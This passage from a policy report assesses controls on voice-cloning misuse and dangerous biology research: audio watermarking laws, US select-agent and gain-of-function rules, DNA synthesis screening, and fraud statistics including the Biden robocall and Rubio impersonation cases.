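Researchers have also tried to build the watermark into the weights by training a speech or music model on watermarked audio, so that it learns to reproduce the watermark along with the sound. According to the thesis on AudioSeal, this is less practical and less robust than adding the watermark after generation. It also doesn't watermark the output of older weights that people have already downloaded.

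### ElevenLabs adopts SynthID

In June 2026 ElevenLabs began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its audio (Sood, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*, 26 June 2026). The change matters more than another laboratory result because fraudsters have used the company's service.

In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher explains on the company's behalf how its audio is watermarked and detected. SynthID hides a different pattern of sound in each file, and anyone can upload a clip to a free web page called the ElevenLabs Audio Detector to check whether it came from ElevenLabs. The company says the pattern survives trimming, compression and speed changes, and that nobody can copy it onto other audio. It also reports a high detection rate and few false alarms, but gives no numbers for either and does not mention telephone calls or re-recording.

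The rollout began with text-to-speech by free users. ElevenLabs had moved voice cloning to its paid plans in 2023, so the first phase would have missed many of the clones most useful for impersonation. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* also lists some paid features and commits ElevenLabs to covering every plan and product during July 2026. No audio from before June 2026 carries the mark, so a negative result from the detector does not rule out that an older clip was made with ElevenLabs.

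Google also made its SynthID checker widely available in Gemini, Chrome and Search in late 2025 and 2026, according to the EBU, the union of European public-service broadcasters. People therefore don't have to find a specialist website, but they still have to suspect the clip and have a copy of it. Someone listening to a frightened voice on the phone usually doesn't suspect it and has no recording to check.

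### What the laws require

The European Union, China and California have passed rules requiring some generated audio to carry a mark. The table summarises the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, China's measures of March 2025, and California's law as amended in October 2025.

| | EU: AI Act, Article 50 | China: labelling measures | California: AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Online services that generate such content; users must declare it when they post it | Developers of generators with more than a million monthly users |
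| What kind of mark | One that software can read, as robust as is technically feasible | A label people can hear or see, plus a hidden one in the file's metadata | A hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time |
| Who must check | Nobody, under this article | Platforms that distribute the content | Large online platforms, from January 2027 |
| Start date | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
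| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Penalties under existing laws | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply. The extension would not cover services launched after 2 August 2026. The Commission also organised a voluntary code of practice to explain what counts as an adequate mark. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine several techniques, since no single one was considered good enough, and offer a free way to check for their marks. The benchmark results support combining techniques. Metadata can fully describe where a file came from but is easily lost, while a watermark holds very little information but is embedded in the audio itself.

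The Chinese rules rely mainly on metadata and on labels that people can notice, such as a spoken notice at the start of a recording. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. A phone call transmits sound but not metadata, so the compulsory metadata label would be useless to the person who answers. A service may leave out the audible label at a customer's request if it keeps a record of that customer for at least six months. The customer record could well be more useful to a police investigation than the label.

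California's hidden disclosure has to include a name, a version number, a date and a unique identifier, which will not fit into AudioSeal's 16 bits. The law also accepts a link to a website with these details, but even a short link needs far more than 16 bits. Companies will probably put the full disclosure in the metadata and use the watermark as a backup.

From January 2027, California will also bar websites that offer models for download from knowingly hosting generators that fail to add the required disclosures. Download sites are a plausible place to enforce the requirement because most people get open models from a few large ones. The rule cannot affect copies that people already have, or stop someone from switching off the mark after downloading a model. The EU AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50.

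A regulator can easily test a hosted service by generating a clip and running the company's detector on it. Tracing an unmarked clip from a real fraud is much harder, because the regulator cannot tell from the missing watermark which tool the fraudster used. The laws are therefore likely to work best on established companies, many of which were already moving towards watermarks. None of the three laws requires a bank or telephone company to check the calls it handles.

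### From a marked clip to a stopped fraud

For a watermark to affect a fraud, several things have to go right in turn. The share of misuse it reaches is roughly:

share made with tools that add a mark × share of marks that survive × share of clips somebody checks × share of detections somebody acts on

With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, the result is 2.4%. Changing one value at a time shows where improvement would help most:

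| Change | Share of misuse reached |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Every mark survives | 3.0% |
| Tools that add a mark account for 90% of misuse | 3.6% |
| Somebody checks half of the clips | 12% |
| Only 10% of marks survive, as might happen with re-recorded calls | 0.3% |
| Half of the fraudsters using marked tools switch to unmarked ones | 1.2% |

Most published research is about watermark survival, but perfect survival would add only 0.6 percentage points here. Raising the checking rate could add much more, and the assumed rate of 10% may be too high. According to MagicShot, people had used Google's checker 50 million times by May 2026, when SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked items. The rate for fraudulent clips could be higher, since people presumably check suspicious items more often than ordinary ones.

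Even the 2.4% is not a reduction in fraud, because an investigator may detect the mark weeks after the victim has sent the money. Detection then helps only if it leads to the culprit, gets the money back or deters the next attempt. A bank could prevent losses directly by scanning calls as they happen, but the technical conditions for watermarking are hardest in live calls, and false alarms do the most harm there.

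San Roman and colleagues hoped that watermarks would allow quick action in cases like the fake Biden call of January 2024. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible for that call within days, more than two years before the company's audio carried the SynthID watermark. Fletcher notes that the company could already trace audio to the user who generated it. The main change with SynthID is that outsiders can check a clip without asking the company.

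Fletcher's announcement does not mention any fraud that a watermark stopped or any culprit that one helped identify. ElevenLabs could start to supply that evidence by publishing how many clips from fraud reports its detector recognises and how many of those lead to a ban or a police referral. Telephone companies could help by playing watermarked speech through their networks and reporting how often the watermark is still detectable at the other end.

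## Biology's limits on funding and materials: before-and-after evidence

Governments can restrict dangerous biology long before publication by controlling who may keep certain microbes, deciding which experiments receive public money, and requiring companies to check orders for DNA needed to rebuild a virus. Most of these rules took effect on a known date, so researchers can compare the years before and after. The best comparison so far covers American research on anthrax and Ebola. It measured the rules' effect on legitimate science and did not count attacks.

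### Who may keep a listed microbe

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) traces the American rules to Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. Harris illegally obtained plague bacteria from an American culture collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. In 1996 Congress told the health department to list dangerous agents and set procedures for transferring them, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. *Pathogen Security* says that anyone who shipped or received a listed agent then had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A laboratory that already had anthrax and never transferred it did not have to register.

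Congress closed that gap after the anthrax letters. The Patriot Act of 2001 barred certain people from having the listed microbes and toxins, known in law as select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required laboratories to register even if they merely possessed a select agent, and required security checks on everyone with access.

*Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes how the check works. A laboratory official requests access for a named person through a secure website and obtains an identifying number from the Justice Department. The applicant fills in a form and supplies two fingerprint cards. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group then reviews the file.

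The background check searches electronic records for legal bars to access. It would probably not have caught Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letter attacks, who had worked at his Army laboratory for about 30 years. In 2012 the government therefore added requirements for the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1. Laboratories must now assess each worker's suitability before granting access, keep assessing it afterwards, and give colleagues a way to report concerns. They also need three physical barriers around the stored agents and a security or police response within 15 minutes.

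The maximum fine per violation is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, with up to five years in prison, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Experiments* mentions four reported violations of a related rule that requires advance approval for some experiments. Two led to fines, which ranged from $40,000 to $1 million.

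The rules closed the route that Harris used, because a culture collection may now send plague bacteria only to a registered laboratory. That is a real obstacle for an outsider without laboratory connections, but less of one for a trained insider or for someone able to isolate a microbe from nature, such as the anthrax bacterium, which still infects livestock. Nobody knows how many people the restriction has deterred.

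### Anthrax and Ebola research before and after 2002

In May 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on the 2001 and 2002 laws. They counted the papers, authors and newcomers in published research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, and used joint authorship to map which organisations worked together. For comparison they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

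They also divided the number of papers by the US research money awarded. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, reported the results, from which the approximate cost per paper follows:

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million, before | Papers per $1 million, after | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
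| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The number of papers and the number of organisations involved both rose after 2002 because the government was spending far more on biodefence. The cost per paper also rose.

The five-fold figure is better read as the combined effect of the rules and the increased spending, and it is hard to say how much of the extra cost came from the rules. If anthrax papers increased while papers per dollar fell from 17 to 3, funding must have grown more than 5.7-fold. A field that receives that much money in a few years will probably publish fewer papers per dollar under any rules, because new laboratories take years to build and some of the money goes to vaccine development, which yields few papers. *Klebsiella* is a good control for changes that affected all of microbiology, such as rising salaries, but a poor one for the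 increase in biodefence money, which presumably went to other microbes.

Interviews suggest that the rules explain much of the fall. Casman told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that some scientists said their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money was going on cameras, guards and walls. Staff had to record precise volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, said that clearance to enter its highest-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010 a new arrival needed six to nine months just to begin training in a lower-security one. A doubling of working time would explain most of the fall for Ebola but only part of it for anthrax.

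Casman had expected some damage that did not appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists from the field and no sign that a few "gatekeeper" institutions had come to dominate it. The Army became much more collaborative.

However, authors on anthrax and Ebola papers turned over faster after 2002, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. An author who disappears from anthrax papers may have retired, switched to another microbe or moved abroad, and turnover figures alone do not distinguish between these reasons.

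The published analysis found that joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola and fell for anthrax, whereas Grant reported that American laboratories working on either were collaborating less with foreign ones. Oddly, the anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, the work that the select agent rules affected least. Perhaps nervousness about the rules discouraged collaboration beyond the work they covered, or perhaps something else, such as tighter visa rules, reduced it.

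### What laboratories gave up

Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the CDC's draft rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Many institutions eventually decided the cost wasn't worth paying.

Berger and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety officers, companies and public health laboratories about what had happened since. Many laboratories had let their registration lapse after the government updated the rules in 2005, and others gave up theirs after the 2012 changes. Security costs were a major factor. The Tier 1 rules were a particular problem for veterinary diagnostic laboratories, because their buildings were about 40 years old on average and staff shared open rooms. To comply, they would have had to enrol nearly everyone, at a cost that could exceed $2,000 a person.

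The interviews show how a rule can have such effects, but Berger and colleagues did not try to estimate how common the effects were. They spoke to a limited number of people and published no count of laboratories that withdrew.

Having fewer laboratories might be safer, since a thief would have fewer places to try and fewer people would have access. Berger and colleagues were more worried about the next outbreak, because a state diagnostic laboratory that has given up its registration has fewer staff with experience of the agent it may need to identify.

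Researchers also lost physical samples. The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes John Galgiani, a microbiologist in Arizona who studied Valley fever, a lung disease that was spreading there. Local laboratories used to send him strains from patients, but under the new transport rules they destroyed the samples instead. This ruled out theft but also kept Galgiani from using them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that a clinical laboratory that identifies a select agent has a week to transfer or destroy it, and that destroying it takes fewer forms and carries less risk of prosecution.

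These burdens can remain after the reason for them is gone. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 Georgetown University study, found published criteria for adding an agent to the list but no clearly defined public procedure for removing one.

### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary halt to experiments that might help the H5N1 virus spread between mammals. They included Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose H5N1 papers had started an ongoing dispute over publication. The halt was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. Scientists in countries that had settled their rules could then resume, while those with American funding waited for a new US review framework, which came out in February 2013.

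The voluntary pause worked in the limited sense that the leading laboratories stopped the research. It suited a small field whose members mostly knew one another and faced a real prospect of harsher rules if they refused. Because the signatories came from several countries, the pause also left less opportunity for work to move abroad than a national ban would have.

The second pause was compulsory for new grants. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible (gain-of-function research). Officials asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily, and later allowed some of the affected projects to continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposals that might create a more dangerous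 pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects went through that review.

Both pauses were largely meant to prevent accidents, since a laboratory cannot leak a virus it does not make. A pause may also reduce deliberate misuse, because there is no virus to steal and no sequence to publish. Neither pause seems to have been studied in the way the Carnegie Mellon study did. Such a study would need to follow the affected scientists' later papers, funders and addresses.

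In May 2024 the government merged this review with its rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) in a single policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement, so the 2024 policy provides no before-and-after evidence.

### Executive Order 14292 and its successor

The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research until new rules were in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices, from May and June 2025, in which the agency began suspending or ending such projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article about the reaction to the new rules, reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

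Tuberculosis research is a surprising target for the suspension, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Critics also objected that some of the halted antibody studies had no direct connection with pathogens. If they are right, the suspension halted much research that would have been of little use to an attacker.

The new policy arrived on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government now sorts the research it is asked to fund as follows:

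| Research | Federal money |
|---|---|
| Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven dangerous outcomes, and could seriously harm society | None |
| Could potentially have such an outcome, and could seriously harm society | Only after an independent body concludes that it does not belong in the first group |
| Takes place in a "country of concern", or abroad with a person or institution of concern | None |
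| Takes place in a country with inadequate oversight and could reasonably pose a threat | Case by case |

The boundary between the first two groups is important and hard to locate. A scientist must declare in writing which side a proposal falls on before applying. If unexpected results push the work into the first group, the scientist must stop immediately and report within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise the problem, both the scientist and the institution can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that say a project poses no such risk.

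Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, and Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins. Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, while Gronvall thought it was intended to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a similar objection from Allen Segal, strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, who wanted investment in safer facilities and training rather than a prohibition.

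Only part of the system was due to be in place by December 2026. Under the policy, funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to universities, and department heads had until mid-January 2027 to publish theirs. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance is out and the review body is working, so they could last into 2027 even if the government meets its deadlines.

### Where the regulated work went

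People who oppose these rules often say that dangerous research will simply move. Some of it has, though the moves that anyone has documented are mostly undramatic:

| Possible move | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| To contractors | At least one drug company closed some of its select agent laboratories and paid contractors instead | More companies will follow if costs rise |
| Abroad | Fewer joint American and foreign papers in part of anthrax research | American scientists will take their work to foreign laboratories |
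| To unregulated microbes | Faster turnover of authors on anthrax and Ebola papers, with unknown destinations | Scientists will choose unlisted agents to avoid delays |
| To private money | No counted cases | Companies and foundations will fund what the government will not |

The contractors are the clearest case, and they do not appear less careful. Contract laboratories also have to register and vet their staff. They recover the cost through higher fees, which the government mostly pays because it funds most of the work.

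Berger and colleagues wrote that trained people may move overseas when they lose their laboratories at home, but they did not say how many scientists had left. Moves may be fewer than critics predict, partly because other countries have tightened their own rules. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* lists France, Canada and Singapore as countries with very strict rules. Hensley told Grant that foreign laws modelled on the American ones had made her partners reluctant to share virus samples. She had spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of a virus that had killed an American soldier. Matching rules therefore reduce the incentive to move abroad, but they also slow exchanges that both countries want.

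The July 2026 policy reduces the incentive to switch to unlisted microbes because its funding rules cover any biological agent that meets its definition. The separate select agent rules still apply only to listed agents. The new policy excludes purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

Privately funded research is harder to control. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, and officials acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. But any institution that receives federal life-science money must now report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. Those reports could provide the first real count of research moving from public to private funders, though outside researchers may not be able to see them all because agencies will treat them as confidential business information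 where appropriate.

### How companies check DNA orders

Someone who cannot get a virus from a laboratory may try to build it from synthetic DNA, which biologists routinely order by sending a company the sequence they want. Companies that screen their orders use software to compare each sequence with DNA from dangerous microbes and genes for toxins. If the software finds a close match, an employee checks what the sequence does and who is ordering it. The company may then ship the order, ask for more information, refuse, or call the authorities.

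Checking the customer is as important as checking the sequence, because a match to a dangerous virus does not by itself make an order suspicious. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of that virus.

Companies began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first private efforts to the 2002 synthesis of poliovirus, the subject of one of the papers that had alarmed Congress. Screening software followed in the mid-2000s. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity. That figure doesn't measure the share of risky orders that are screened.

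In April 2024 the US government told scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screen orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Executive Order 14292 required that framework to be revised too. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

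NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new requirements. Approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who buys from another supplier can lose federal funding, and the violation can count against the whole university.

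An attacker is unlikely to be spending a federal grant, so the policy affects attackers only indirectly, by giving suppliers a commercial reason to screen. A company with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but it doesn't have to. A company with only private customers has little reason to screen, and may win business by being quicker and cheaper if it doesn't.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to extend screening further. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers were among those who signed a June 2026 open letter supporting compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support makes sense because a law covering all manufacturers would stop rivals from undercutting them.

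In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties on DNA suppliers as part of a Biotech Act. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024.

### What tests of the screening found

Researchers have tested DNA screening much as auditors have tested consent checks on voice-cloning services. In a trial described in 2024, Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers ordered harmless pieces of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 shipped them. This is a poor result, though the testers knew far more about screening than most criminals would, and pieces of DNA are still far from a working virus.

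The 2025 *Science* paper from Microsoft and its partners tested only the screening software. Some of its data is under managed access. Screening tools often missed AI-redesigned versions of known toxins, but after developers updated them, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Such a fix can be distributed like any other software patch, so DNA screening is one of the few areas of biology where the comparison with computer security is reasonably accurate.

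Neither test measures how many dangerous orders real attackers have placed, or how many of those orders companies have stopped. But the phased start of the new American policy is a good opportunity to measure whether screening improves. NIST is due to test suppliers and their software with mock attacks. If it sent the same kinds of test order to the same companies before and after October 2027, including companies that serve only private customers, it could compare the share of test orders that got through. The private-only companies would make a reasonable control group, and any growth in their sales would be a sign of displacement.

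### Why a DNA supplier can refuse and a downloaded file cannot

A DNA manufacturer is a plausible chokepoint because it makes each order from scratch. Customers must send a sequence, a payment and a delivery address before they receive anything, so the company can check all three and refuse the order. If the company tightens its rules, it can apply them to the next day's orders.

A developer that publishes a speech model loses control over who has it after the first download, as Microsoft found when it tried to withdraw VibeVoice. A DNA company that stops selling a sequence has a similar but much smaller problem. Customers who already have the DNA can copy it and pass it on, but copying it takes a laboratory, equipment and skill, and each copy has to be physically sent.

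In speech, the nearest equivalent to a DNA supplier is a hosted cloning service, which also receives every request. Both can enforce checks only on their own customers, so the 80% estimate is less reassuring than it looks. A determined group that wants one piece of DNA needs to find only one supplier that doesn't check its customers.

The chokepoint may also weaken as DNA synthesizers get smaller. Benchtop models make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, much as a downloaded voice model makes speech on the customer's own computer. Under the November policy, federally funded laboratories may buy only machines that run a job only if a verified screening program has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like a watermark built into an open model, this safeguard has to work on equipment the user controls. But a machine is harder to copy than a file, and its manufacturer can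 at least check who is buying it.

DNA screening should burden honest scientists much less than the select agent rules have. A biologist with an unusual order may have to wait for a call from the supplier, and suppliers will pass on the cost of software and of keeping records for eight years. An anthrax researcher has to deal with the select agent rules whenever a new student joins, a visitor arrives or a sample moves to another container.

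## Records of actual misuse and of enforcement

A DNA supplier can count the orders it refuses, and a voice-cloning company can count the accounts it closes, but neither count shows whether harm fell. To find that out, researchers have to look at the frauds and attacks themselves. Governments and banks keep detailed records of fraud. The main gap in these records is that they rarely include the tool the criminal used. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that a short table covers the best-known ones.

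### What the American figures count

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In these scams, the criminal pretends to be someone the victim trusts, by text, phone, email or any other means. The totals do not separate cloned voices from other impersonation, so they cannot show how much of the increase came from voice cloning, which became cheap over the same years. Some of the recent growth clearly has another cause. Reports of government impostors rose 40% in 2025, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to text messages demanding unpaid road tolls.

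The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring cloned voices. It covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and counts those that mention AI:

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million |
| Fake job applicants and other employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
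| Romance and confidence scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| All crimes | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million |

"AI" here includes invented profiles, fake videos and chatbots that write messages. The closest figure for cloned voices is for "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, about 0.6% of the AI-related losses and 0.02% of all losses.

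The true figure could be much higher. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise AI was involved, and the same must be true of voice cloning, since a good clone goes unnoticed. The figure may also include calls that involved no cloning. A grandmother who heard a sobbing stranger on a bad line may decide afterwards that the voice was cloned, and there is usually no recording to check.

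The FBI's complaint tables have no AI category for 2023 or 2024, so they cannot show whether misuse changed after ElevenLabs put cloning behind a paywall in 2023 or began blocking politicians' voices in 2024. The 2025 figures are a baseline for judging later controls, as long as the bureau keeps counting the same way.

### Falling impersonation losses in Britain

British banks have a longer series, divided by type of scam. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, gives these losses:

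| Type of fraud | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal poses as the police or the victim's bank | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m | −60% |
| Criminal poses as the head of the victim's company | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m | −56% |
| Criminal gets into a telephone banking account | £15.5m | £16.7m | £7.9m | −49% |
| Romance scam | £30.9m | £31.8m | £39.2m | +27% |
| Investment scam | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m | +29% |

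A convincing artificial voice should help with the first three types of fraud, but all three fell while voice cloning went from a research result to a cheap subscription service. Any increase caused by cloning was evidently too small to outweigh whatever was reducing these frauds, though cloning may have slowed the decline. The British categories do not separately count callers who pose as relatives, the fraud that most people associate with cloned voices.

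Losses and cases of telephone banking fraud were both the lowest on record in 2025, despite warnings about voice cloning. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, warned that cloned voices could defeat the voice checks some banks use to identify callers, and OpenAI's Sam Altman was still warning banks about those checks in July 2025. UK Finance calls voice-recognition software "an effective prevention tool", but adds that fewer customers now bank by phone, which would reduce fraud whether or not the software worked. Criminals also have other targets, and cases of mobile banking fraud rose 21% in the same year, so voice checks could be easy to beat but seldom attacked.

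Companies that sell fraud detection tend to publish more alarming numbers. BioCatch, which sells software that detects suspicious behaviour in bank accounts, wrote in a foreword to the same report that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose 62% in 2025. Banks' confirmed cases of authorised fraud, where a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment, rose 7%. Both figures could be right if the banks stopped most of the extra attempts, but BioCatch has a commercial interest in reporting a growing threat and does not say how many attempts involved a cloned voice.

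### The Biden robocalls

The best-documented misuse of voice cloning, and one of the cheapest, is a fake recording of President Biden telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary on 23 January 2024. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, sent the script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician who had already made him an imitation of Senator Lindsey Graham, according to KRDO. Carpenter made the recording with ElevenLabs. It took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, and Kramer's side paid him $150, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him*.

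The US Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Kramer arranged the calls. He wrote "malarkey" into the script because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. The voice told voters, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Kramer chose to display the phone number of a former state party chair who was running a Biden write-in campaign. He had found the number in public election filings, and he wanted a local one because people are more likely to answer it. A calling company placed 9,581 calls on the evening of 21 January.

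Most of the deception did not depend on AI. Kramer needed a list of likely voters, a company willing to dial them, a false caller ID number and some knowledge of how Biden talks. A human impressionist could have read the script. The clone made the recording cheaper and faster to produce, and Kramer had it the day after he ordered the calls.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, analysed the recording and identified ElevenLabs' technology. Fortune (2024) reported on 27 January, six days after the calls, that ElevenLabs had traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account. ElevenLabs' paywall, by then a year old, did not stop Carpenter, but because there was an account, the company could find and close it.

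Punishing the people responsible took much longer:

| Who | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lingo Telecom, which carried calls | The FCC proposed a $2 million fine | Agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million |
| Kramer | The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 | Refuses to pay |
| Kramer | New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | A jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025 |
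| Kramer | Three voters and the League of Women Voters sued him | A judge ordered him in November 2025 to pay $22,500; he refuses |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, which sent the calls | The same lawsuit | Agreed to a plan to prevent such messages |

New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that Kramer admitted organising the calls. He testified that he had meant to warn the country about AI. He also argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, held against the national party's wishes. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he would have faced decades in prison if convicted, and that he dismissed the civil case as a publicity stunt. The judge in that case also banned him from organising such calls anywhere in the country.

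The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false phone number, not for using a cloned voice. American law forbids displaying misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the caller says. The FCC noted that a cloned voice can help prove that intent. If Kramer had displayed his own number, this law would not have applied, however convincing the cloned voice was.

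### The Rubio voicemails

In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The user contacted at least three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department concluded that the aim was probably to get access to information or accounts, according to a cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Fortune (2025) reported that the department sent a warning to every embassy and consulate.

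Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages impersonating the secretary of state had deceived any recipients. The attempt took few resources, though, and the sender risked little. Signal did not require the account's owner to prove their identity, and neither a suspect nor the cloning tool has been publicly named.

The Rubio messages resembled a wider campaign that the authorities were slow to recognise. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been impersonating senior officials since April, but by December it had moved the starting date back to 2023 or earlier. According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the criminal sends a text or an AI-generated voice message, chats briefly about something the target knows well, and quickly suggests moving to an encrypted app. The criminal later asks for login codes,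 passport copies, money or introductions.

If the bureau overlooked more than a year of messages to well-connected people with security staff, it has probably missed much more fraud against ordinary families. The revised date also suggests that a rise in reported cases may not mean a rise in misuse, because investigators find more cases once they know what to look for.

### Hosted services or open weights?

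Displacement is easiest to test by finding out which tools offenders actually used. If controls on hosted services push criminals towards open models, the share of frauds committed with open models should rise after each new control. Few cases can contribute to such a test:

| Misuse | Tool | Type of tool | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar voices saying hateful things, early 2023 | ElevenLabs | Hosted service | The company acknowledged misuse |
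| Biden robocalls, January 2024 | ElevenLabs | Hosted service, after the paywall | Pindrop's analysis and Carpenter's account |
| Unspecified misuse, August–September 2025 | VibeVoice | Open weights | Microsoft's notice, without details |
| Rubio and other US officials, 2023–2025 | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Romance scam in Taipei | Unknown | Unknown | – |

The OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Used in Major Romance Scam in Taipei* (2026) describes a group of men who used voice-changing software to pose as women from dating sites. The police seized a Ferrari and designer goods, which the authorities are now auctioning. Although the title refers to voice cloning, the account does not mention the men copying any particular person's voice. A consent check could not have stopped them if they used a generic female voice.

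The Biden robocalls, like the frauds with commercial tools that Brookman described to the Senate, are mild evidence against displacement. Carpenter apparently preferred a good, easy product at $1 to a free model that he would have had to install. But he thought of himself as a freelancer doing a small job, and a professional fraudster might be more careful.

Hosted services will also be over-represented among cases where the tool is known, because they keep account records and open models do not. Suppose that criminals use hosted and open tools equally often, and that investigators identify the tool in 30% of hosted cases but only 3% of open ones. About 91% of the cases with an identified tool would then involve a hosted service. We therefore cannot tell how common open models are in fraud by counting the tools named in news reports. A change in the hosted share over time would be more informative,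 provided investigators had not become better at identifying one kind of tool.

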